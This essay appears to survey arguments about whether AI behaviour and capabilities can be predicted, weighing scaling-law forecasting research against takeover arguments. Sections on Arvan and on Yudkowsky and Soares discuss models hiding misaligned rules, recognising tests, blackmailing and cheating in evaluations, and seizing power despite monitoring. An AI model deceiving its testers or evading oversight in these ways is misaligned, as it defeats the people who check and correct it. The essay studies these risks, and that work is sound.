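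Steinhardt defines complex adaptive systems as having parts that interact and adapt, which an observer can check without trying to control the system. This definition doesn't assume that such systems are hard to control, so he needs separate evidence for that claim, but nearly all his examples are cases where control failed.

Many of these examples are also first attempts. A city whose new road fills with traffic can try a toll next and learn from the result. Hendrycks describes several interventions that worked after years of effort. The World Health Organization began an intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967 and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which has begun to recover. Even antibiotics are a success overall. Resistant bacteria kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States,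 but antibiotics were saving an estimated 200,000 lives a year there in the early 2000s.

People can learn from a failure only if they can recover from it. In the 1930s, Australia imported cane toads to eat beetles that were destroying sugar cane. The toads poisoned native animals and multiplied, and attempts to control them have largely failed. Hendrycks writes that society can't risk some catastrophes even once, which is hard to reconcile with relying on trial and error. Developers can make mistakes on small, contained models, but he acknowledges that the lessons may not hold for larger ones. Trial and error can therefore justify confidence about failures that developers can notice and reverse, such as false answers, but much less confidence about a failure that leaves nobody able to try again.

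Steinhardt considered the objection that neural networks are too different from markets and ecosystems because artificial neurons, unlike people and animals, don't adapt for their own ends. He replied that groups of neurons might still behave like agents, and compared them to the compulsions of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who sometimes produce reasons for a compulsion and resist getting rid of it. He added that a deployed network is part of a larger system that does contain people. For example, some users try to get around its safeguards, and developers' attempts to stop them prompt new tricks.

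The comparison with compulsions shows that a brain can contain something like a stubborn sub-agent, but not that trained networks do. A deployed model also differs from a population of bacteria because, as Hendrycks notes, large language models generally stay fixed after training. The point about users is stronger, but it supports a claim about AI together with its surroundings and is little evidence about what happens inside a network.

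### Predicting a smarter agent

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals. If a person could predict its decisions accurately, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent. That would contradict the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

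Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict an AI's outcomes without predicting its individual actions. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would choose, but they knew it would try to win. He still concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, though people can make it safer. His later paper *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* adds that "safer" isn't good enough when human survival is at stake.

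At most, the proof shows that nobody can predict every decision. It doesn't rule out predicting what all the decisions have in common. A beginner can't predict which move a chess program will play next, but can be sure that it will be legal. A safety guarantee likewise requires only that the system's behaviour stay outside a specified harmful set. It may be impossible to prove this for a powerful AI system, but showing that it is impossible would take a separate argument.

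In an essay for a contest on AI risk, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no fairly simple procedure could tell engineers for certain whether an AI system's behaviour would stay within acceptable limits. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it deliberates. If such a procedure existed, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and would then know part of the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption.

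Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have no proof of their starting assumption, which they defend as intuitively plausible. They also accept that people can often predict their own choices with high probability. For example, someone can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They therefore say that their argument counts against provably safe AI but not against assurances that give a probability. They doubt that anyone has a reliable way to calculate the margin of error in such an assurance, but this is a practical difficulty that better methods might remove.

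### What tests leave open

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), that testing can't make AI reliably safe either. Developers can test a model in only a limited number of situations, while a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-word prompts. Some of the most important situations are also impossible to test. No language model has ever had power over humanity, so nobody has seen how one would use it.

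Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Before that date, both rules fit all the evidence. Since infinitely many harmful rules fit any set of test results, Arvan concludes that researchers can never reliably tell whether a model is aligned.

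The date in the example has now passed, but a rule with a later date would fit the evidence just as well. The same problem applies to nearly everything people trust. Aspirin might be harmless until 2030 and poisonous from then on, and no experiment today can rule that out. People take aspirin anyway because they think such a change is extremely unlikely.

We can't infer how likely harmful rules are from how many there are. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model is honest. She gives a 5% chance to the rule that it will start lying after one year, 2.5% to the rule that it will start after two years, and so on, halving the chance each time. There are infinitely many harmful rules, but their total probability is 10%. If the model is still honest after the first year, she can discard the first of these rules, and the total falls to about 5%.

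Arvan's argument is helped by a difference between language models and aspirin, which is that language models can recognise tests and give the answers that testers want, as Arvan points out. A model might therefore behave well until it has real power, however long that takes, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it would still behave well once it had power. Tests alone can't guarantee how a model will behave in very different conditions, but they can support a weaker assurance if there is independent reason to think that the model would behave similarly in those conditions.

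As a remedy, Arvan suggests controlling AI the way societies control people, through police, armed forces and social incentives. But deterrence depends on predicting how an AI system will respond to threats. A model that had learned to obey only until it could defeat the police would also pass every test before then.

### From "not guaranteed safe" to "dangerous"

A proof that nobody can guarantee safety would not show that catastrophe is likely. Its probability might still be one in three or one in a billion.

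In 2023 Steinhardt wrote that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in deep networks, but that he expected them to arise. He did not put a number on this forecast. The complex systems objection is to first-principles reasoning, so it doesn't directly apply to his forecast, which generalises from observed systems. The forecast does raise Narayanan and Kapoor's question about the right reference class. Firms and species that failed to preserve themselves have mostly disappeared, which helps explain why the survivors seem to have self-preservation as a goal. Developers select neural networks mainly for doing their tasks well, so the pressure towards self-preservation may be weaker. Steinhardt's list also includes traffic and the climate, neither of which has any obvious drive to survive. His examples are a good reason to look for power-seeking in AI systems, but they don't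 establish that it is likely.

Yampolskiy is much more confident. At the end of a paper on the unpredictability of superintelligence, he states that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, meaning goals useful for achieving almost any other goal. He can defend this by saying that an agent's goals may be predictable even when its actions are not. But then a developer can use the same argument to defend a claim that some design will reliably have harmless goals. To reject that claim, Yampolskiy would need evidence about the design, not just the unpredictability of its individual actions.

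Arvan writes that if language models were misaligned, people would probably find out only after the models had hidden it for long enough to cause harm. Saying "probably" requires a judgement about which hidden rules are likely, and we can't make that judgement by counting the rules that fit the evidence.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refuse to put a probability on catastrophe, but say their argument is a reason to think it more likely. They reason that if alignment may be impossible, current work on it reduces the danger less than people hope. This is reasonable advice for someone who was counting on that work, but it assumes that AI would be dangerous without alignment, a forecast that needs its own defence.

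They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy advanced AI. Hendrycks agrees, and borrows former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig's argument that nobody should need evidence that a gun is loaded before refusing to play Russian roulette. The comparison is persuasive partly because people lose nothing by refusing to play, whereas they could lose a great deal by giving up advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor instead place the burden on whoever wants to restrict AI. Complexity makes it hard for either side to meet the burden of proof, but doesn't settle which side should bear it.

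## The case that outcomes can be predicted when details cannot

A forecaster who can't follow the parts of a system may still be able to predict what the whole will do. Engineers build bridges without using quantum mechanics, and economists forecast recessions, imperfectly, without tracking every shopper. Krakauer and colleagues use these examples to argue that emergence makes prediction easier. In their view, a system has emergent properties only if a few summary variables "screen off" its details, meaning that once a forecaster knows those variables, learning more about the parts doesn't improve the forecast.

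On this view, nobody may still be able to predict a system's emergent behaviour by analysing its parts, but that matters less because someone with the right summary variables doesn't need that analysis.

### When a summary is enough

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and think the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
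- Criticality: the system changes abruptly as some quantity varies, as water does when it freezes, and a new description fits the new state.
- Compression: the system builds shortened representations and uses them to work better.
- Novel bases: the system finds a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities that the system gained on one task also work on others.

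Compression and novel bases concern what happens inside a learning system, so observing its behaviour isn't enough to confirm them. For instance, a sudden jump in a language model's test scores doesn't show that the network has reorganised itself.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, as water molecules do. In knowledge-in emergence, the complexity comes from an environment that the system has learned from or adapted to, as with brains, economies and language models. Physicists can derive the properties of water from a single kind of molecule, but training adjusts each connection in a network separately, so there may be no simple law for the whole. Knowledge-in systems can still have simple descriptions. A flock of birds, for example, moves as a unit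 because each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them. But a network might absorb its training data detail by detail, without forming any simpler description. Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that language models have formed such descriptions is suggestive but incomplete.

### A predictable pattern in an unpredictable system

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for summaries of the 256 simple rules for rows of black and white cells. Wolfram had conjectured that many of the complicated ones are computationally irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with one coarse cell, and checked whether the coarse row followed a rule of its own. If f is the original rule, C the coarse-graining,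 g the coarse rule and T the number of original steps in one coarse step, they required that

C(fᵀ(a)) = g(C(a)) for every starting row a.

In words, running the system and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it first and then running the summary.

Under rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. Otherwise it becomes white. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld put the cells in groups of three and coloured a group black only if all three cells were black. They found that the row of groups follows rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which a group becomes black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

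If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the patterns that produce a black cell are 001, 100 and 111. To produce three black cells in a row, three of these patterns must overlap, which is possible only in 11111. So three adjacent black cells can come only from five, five only from seven, and so on. A run of L black cells therefore shrinks to L − 2t after t steps. If the longest run in the starting row has 101 cells, no three adjacent black cells will be left after 50 steps, whatever the rest of the row looks like.

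The details remain hard to predict. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells in the starting row without changing the coarse row. The effects spread through the detailed pattern without limit, but the coarse pattern did not change.

But nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld count rule 110 as the only proven case among the 256, because it can carry out any computation. That standard is looser than Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, so they left the question open. Rule 110 also has a predictable summary, but it contains almost no information. The sequence 01010 can't arise after the first row, so its continued absence is predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an automaton in which every cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that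 follows rule 128. The whole automaton is irreducible, and the digits are predictable only because the letters never affect them.

They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16, including rule 30, have none or whether the search just needed more computing power.

To apply this result to AI, someone would have to show that there are summary variables whose future depends mainly on their own present values and not on the details left out, and would have to identify those variables. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search for them because they knew the exact rule and could try it on every small block. Nobody has such a rule for advanced AI and the society around it, although some researchers hope that scaling laws will turn out to be summary laws for what models can do. The variables must also bear on the question being asked, since a reliable forecast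 that 01010 will never appear doesn't help answer other questions about rule 110.

### Predicting that Stockfish will win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose summarizing a very capable AI by the outcome it is steering towards. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. To predict its moves, you would have to play at least as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it will win. They conclude that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve the outcome it is steering towards.

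In chess, this prediction rests on a well-tested summary variable, the Elo rating. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula ignores openings, tactics and individual moves, but players trust it because it roughly fits the results of a great many games.

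Describing an AI by its goal is a similar kind of coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues say that folk psychology, which explains people's behavior by their beliefs and desires, is in many ways a successful coarse-grained theory, because it often lets us predict what people will do without knowing anything about their neurons.

To get from chess to a forecast of catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares need three premises:

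1. A superintelligent AI will steer towards a stable target.
2. It will be capable enough to reach the target even if people resist.
3. The target will conflict with human survival.

The analogy gives some support to premise 2, because it shows that a big enough advantage in skill can make the result predictable when the moves aren't. But chess players start with equal forces, whereas people currently control the power stations, factories and armies. Stockfish would lose to a beginner who knew the basic checkmates if it started with only its king. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, argues similarly that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people could make a takeover harder by tightening security at AI companies and biology laboratories and by using cheap models to monitor more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply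 that a superintelligence could find strategies that no human can anticipate. That may be true, but nobody has a formula that predicts the result of a contest between AI and humanity the way ratings predict the results of chess games.

The analogy assumes premise 1, since Stockfish's programmers gave it the aim of winning. Developers don't write a language model's aims into its code. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that Stockfish "wants" to protect its queen.

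Premise 3 also holds automatically in chess, because one player's win is the other's loss. If Stockfish were programmed to help its opponent win, its skill would make that win more certain. The argument from predictable outcomes therefore supports trusting a superintelligence with benevolent aims as much as it supports fearing one with hostile aims.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't expect an AI to have benevolent aims. Good predictors tend to agree, because there is only one reality to check their predictions against. But two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides, because skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals someone has. More training will tend to correct an AI's false beliefs without necessarily improving its aims. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced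 but left them with a craving for ice cream.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. Evolution can affect the brain only through genes, while training directly adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so we can often predict values from upbringing.

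Yudkowsky and Soares also write that an AI's mature preferences will be practically impossible to predict. They can combine this with premise 3 if nearly all the targets an AI might acquire would be bad for people. But, as with Arvan's harmful rules, we can't infer how likely the bad targets are from how many there are.

### Should a theory of the end predict the middle?

Critics ask why a theory that can predict the end can't also predict what will happen on the way. They point out that a climate scientist with a forecast for 2100 also has one for 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. Yudkowsky has replied that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. People who agree with him give the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that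 it will last an hour is 1/2⁶⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion.

The example doesn't help them much. Anyone who knows the half-life can also predict that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, and physicists are confident in their prediction for the full hour because they have checked many predictions like the one for the first minute.

A better reply is that a theory can be testable against some rivals and not others. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both expect AI to become vastly more capable, and disagree only about whether it will then kill everyone. New evidence E multiplies the odds between their theories by P(E | pessimist is right)/P(E | optimist is right). If both theories make the same predictions until the last moment, this ratio stays at 1 until then and the odds don't change. The optimist's theory is then just as untestable as the pessimist's,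 though that isn't a reason to be confident in either.

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable in practice, because it makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do say that existing models have behaved as their theory predicts, by blackmailing people in tests and cheating on programming tasks. But they give little weight to friendly behaviour, because developers train chatbots to seem friendly whatever is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues compare discounting friendly behaviour in this way to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

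If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as evidence for their theory, they must count friendly behaviour as evidence against it, though that evidence may be weak. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks serious misbehaviour has a 90% chance of appearing in tests if the theory is true and a 60% chance if it's false. Seeing the misbehaviour should raise that person's confidence in the theory to 60%. If the misbehaviour never appears, their confidence should fall to 20%.

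The book does describe one path to disaster in detail, in a story about an AI called Sable. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds this combination implausible. Leading developers already test their models for dangerous behaviour, and the European Union has an AI law. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an illustration, so this doesn't refute them, but it does show that their theory predicts little about the years before superintelligence.

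### Chaos and steering

Another objection is that chaos would limit a superintelligence's plans as much as it limits ours. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and computers can play chess much better than people. But in pinball no intelligence can plan a shot of more than a few bounces, because tiny errors grow too fast. Weather can't be predicted in detail more than about ten days ahead. Parts of the brain may be chaotic over less than a second, which would stop an AI from simulating a particular person to work out exactly what to say to them. So we can dismiss stories in which an AI takes over the world by making one carefully chosen remark that sets off a long series of coincidences.

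The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence is less of an advantage over long periods, because even the best planner then has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but doubts that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Finding good rules of thumb is difficult, and many things that people do badly aren't inherently unpredictable.

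A more direct reply is that a planner who can keep making corrections doesn't need to see far ahead. Stockfish chooses a new move after each reply from its opponent, without predicting the whole game. The chaotic rule xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ) shows how much corrections can help. Someone who can measure x only to within 0.001 cannot predict it beyond about ten steps. But suppose they want to keep x close to 0.75, a value the rule leaves unchanged. A small deviation d from 0.75 becomes roughly −2d at the next step. If they measure the deviation each time and add twice the measured value to the next x, they cancel all but about twice the measurement error. Starting nearby, they can keep x within about 0.002 of 0.75 indefinitely.

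Chaos therefore doesn't prevent an AI from steering towards a distant goal, but the AI would need to observe the results of its actions, correct them often and survive its mistakes. An AI that was trying to avoid attention would have fewer chances to correct its actions, and each correction would give people another chance to notice it. People defending against the AI can also use feedback to adjust their plans.

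### Do AI failures look like the pursuit of a goal?

If an AI's goal summarises its behaviour well, its failures should tend to be consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models the same tasks many times. A model that makes the same mistake every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, but no single goal explains mistakes that keep changing.

They divided each model's error into two parts:

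Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors come entirely from variance.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, with at least 30 attempts at each question or task. These included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks, and questions such as whether the model would mind being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

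The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much less consistent.

The effect of model size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these networks grew, which suggests that they learned the target before they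 learned to reach it reliably.

In a blog post on the paper, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI determinedly pursuing a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by a forum user called RobertM, objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, and an excellent model whose few errors are random is highly incoherent. In the programming tasks, if a model's code passes a test in a fraction p of attempts, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence on that test is the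 variance divided by the error, which equals p, the pass rate. A model that improves from passing 3 attempts in 30 to passing 27 therefore becomes nine times as "incoherent".

One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing term for what they measured, which was whether errors are consistent across attempts, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence.

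The finding about longer reasoning is better supported, because it holds when accuracy is about the same. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that it may be due to the questions rather than the models. A long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one, whoever is reasoning.

The experiments are some evidence against assuming that every capable AI has a stable target. But they mostly measure mistakes on tasks with known correct answers, and a model that gets a physics question wrong usually isn't trying to achieve anything. A model that was hiding a harmful goal could answer every question correctly. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't easily measure open-ended or hidden goals. They also worry that if developers train models on badly chosen objectives, consistent errors will dominate as the models improve.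 They did the research in the summer of 2025. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires staying on target for a long time.

Random failures would be easier to forecast than consistent ones. If a model fails independently on 1% of its runs, it will fail about 100 times in 10,000, give or take about 10, and its developers can measure that rate before they release it. They can also reduce the scatter by averaging several attempts, although this doesn't work for irreversible actions. A model with a stable harmful goal might behave perfectly in all 10,000 test runs and then fail every time once its circumstances changed.

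## Can new AI abilities be forecast before they appear?

Developers can test a finished model to see how often it fails, but they have to make some of the most important safety decisions before the model exists. For example, a company about to train a larger model would like to know whether the model will be able to break into computer networks, so that the company can tighten its security first. People who doubt that such forecasts are possible often point to emergent abilities, which smaller models almost entirely lack but larger ones have.

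### Sudden jumps in test scores

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extending the trend from smaller models. One of their examples is arithmetic. Smaller versions of the language model GPT-3 scored almost nothing on a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying short numbers, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that researchers had identified 137 emergent abilities.

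Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability pᴸ. For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

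| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

The model improves steadily, but on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers, its score jumps from very low to fairly high. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't really, but it roughly matched GPT-3's results on arithmetic. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other checks only whether the multiple-choice option the model ranks highest is correct.

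So a jump in a score isn't good evidence of a jump inside the model. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article about the paper from the Stanford University institute HAI, went further under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", but that conclusion doesn't follow. All-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about, since a program with one wrong character may not run at all. Someone worried about misuse should care a great deal whether a model succeeds 1% or 36% of the time. The formula does make it possible to forecast the change by tracking accuracy per token, but only if that accuracy follows a trend that somebody can extrapolate.

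Hidden progress can also fail to show when an ability will appear. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, while their scores stayed near chance. But this didn't let them predict how large a model would have to be before its score rose. Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On certain tasks, performance rose sharply only once this measure passed a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit.

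### Why predictable loss doesn't mean predictable abilities

Developers can forecast one thing about a new model very well, which is its loss. For each token in a text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. Averaged over a large body of text, this measures how badly the model predicts. A common scaling law for it is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

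where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and researchers estimate the other five numbers from smaller models. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If α is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as large a second term. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A few summary quantities predict the result of adjusting billions of parameters, without anyone tracking what happens to each of them.

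But knowing a model's loss isn't enough to know what the model can do. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that learns arithmetic perfectly might cut its loss on those tokens from 3 to 0, which would lower its average loss by only 0.00003. The model could gain this ability at almost any point on the loss curve without visibly changing it.

Multiple-choice tests add a further difficulty. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve tests and measured how closely the result on each question followed the amount of computation used in training. On the science test that serves as their main example, the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. Once they compared the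 right answer with the wrong options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high.

Suppose a small model answering a multiple-choice question gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong answer 0.5%, with the rest going to words outside the options. A larger model gives the right answer 2% and the wrong one 3%. The right answer is now twice as likely, but the larger model picks the wrong one. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Giving partial credit for the probability on the right answer hardly helped, so smoother scoring doesn't fully solve the problem of emergent abilities.

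### How often do abilities follow a trend?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

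Small changes in method also altered the trends. Researchers comparing models trained on different data need to measure loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues switched that text from web text to computer code, the training data that had looked better for one task looked worse. Two laboratories trained models on the same collection of text, but results on a test of common-sense questions followed an irregular curve in one laboratory's experiments and a clean one in the other's.

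The figure of 39% depends on what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, but a curve that fails that test can still be possible to forecast. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many past training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network forecast the model's later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard S-shaped formula had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network also estimated its own uncertainty well, as the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

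This forecast is made by induction from similar runs. It does well because researchers have published thousands of curves for small models on familiar tests, but it might do much worse on a kind of ability those records don't cover.

Lourie and colleagues suggested in 2025 that better technique might remove some of the difficulty. A follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), found that better technique can make loss easier to predict. Other researchers had concluded that scaling laws break down in models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as how fast the network adjusts its parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they found no usable law. With 64 they saw one, and with 256 it accurately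 predicted the loss of larger models. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Careless measurement therefore explained part of what had looked like a limit on prediction. Anyone who cites a failed forecast as proof that a system is inherently unpredictable has to rule out careless measurement first. But the follow-up doesn't show that the 28 tasks with no clean trend are predictable, because it concerns loss rather than abilities. Lourie and colleagues found that models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they learned from the same data, and developers frequently change their data. Extrapolation also magnified small errors, so laws that gave similar predictions near the fitted model sizes gave very different ones for much larger models.

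Another approach is to forecast the best score that anyone will get from a given amount of computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from thousands of models to estimate a level that 98% of models with similar computation don't exceed. On four of six tests, a level fitted to earlier models held for later ones to within 2 percentage points. On difficult mathematics, the level kept rising because developers found better ways to train models after the initial stage of learning from text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training method could raise the other levels too.

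### Forecasting from a score of zero

When small models all score zero on a test, forecasters have no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this problem in *Hinted Scaling Laws* by making the test easier in a controlled way.

They begin with problems that have worked solutions and show the model part of the solution. One method reveals the beginning, and another reveals the whole text with some words blanked out. The hint level H is the fraction revealed. At H = 0 the model takes the original test, and at H = 1 it sees the whole solution, except that the first method still withholds the final answer. A third method lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token that the weaker one writes. Models that can't solve any of the problems unaided start to solve some with help, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get larger.

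Next, they fit one formula to all the scores at once:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the logarithm of the training computation or of the number of parameters, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A and B set the top and bottom of the curve, and F is a floor for models that solve only an occasional problem. The important part is β₁C + β₂H, which makes hints and scale interchangeable in the model. Suppose that in the fitted model, raising the hint level by 0.2 helps as much as using ten times the computation. If a small model needs a hint level of 0.6 to solve half the problems, then a model trained with a thousand times as much computation should solve half of them without any hint.

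The last step is to set H to zero and read off the forecast for a larger model.

The best demonstration used a family of models called Delphi and a set of school mathematics problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. They then forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

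Across all the families and tests, which included competition mathematics and very hard expert questions, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. In one case, the standard method had only two small models to work from and forecast a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

The result makes it hard to maintain that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle. Wei and colleagues were right that researchers can't tell from small models' scores when an ability will appear, but they can predict it from other measurements of the same models.

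But the method has only a short record. The larger models already existed, so the researchers were testing it on data they had set aside, not predicting the future. Only one of the five model families was designed for studying scale, with every model trained in the same way. Chance variation between training runs also affected the forecasts a great deal. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several runs at most sizes, but 10.2 with only the original run at each size. The forecast that came within 3 points relied on a teacher that had access to the full solution.

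The method also requires a known task with reference solutions. A company worried about hacking could write out an expert's attack on a test network, carry out part of it, and see whether small models can finish the rest. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose hints of this kind for tasks with many steps, but they haven't tried them on safety tests. They also expect it to become harder to write problems that have clear, verified solutions and that the best models can't already solve.

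Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead give a model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token, on the theory that a model may recognise the right steps before it can produce them. This roughly halved the error in forecasting scores later in training, over an 18-fold range of computation. The method, too, works only where somebody can supply a solution.

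### Watching an ability form

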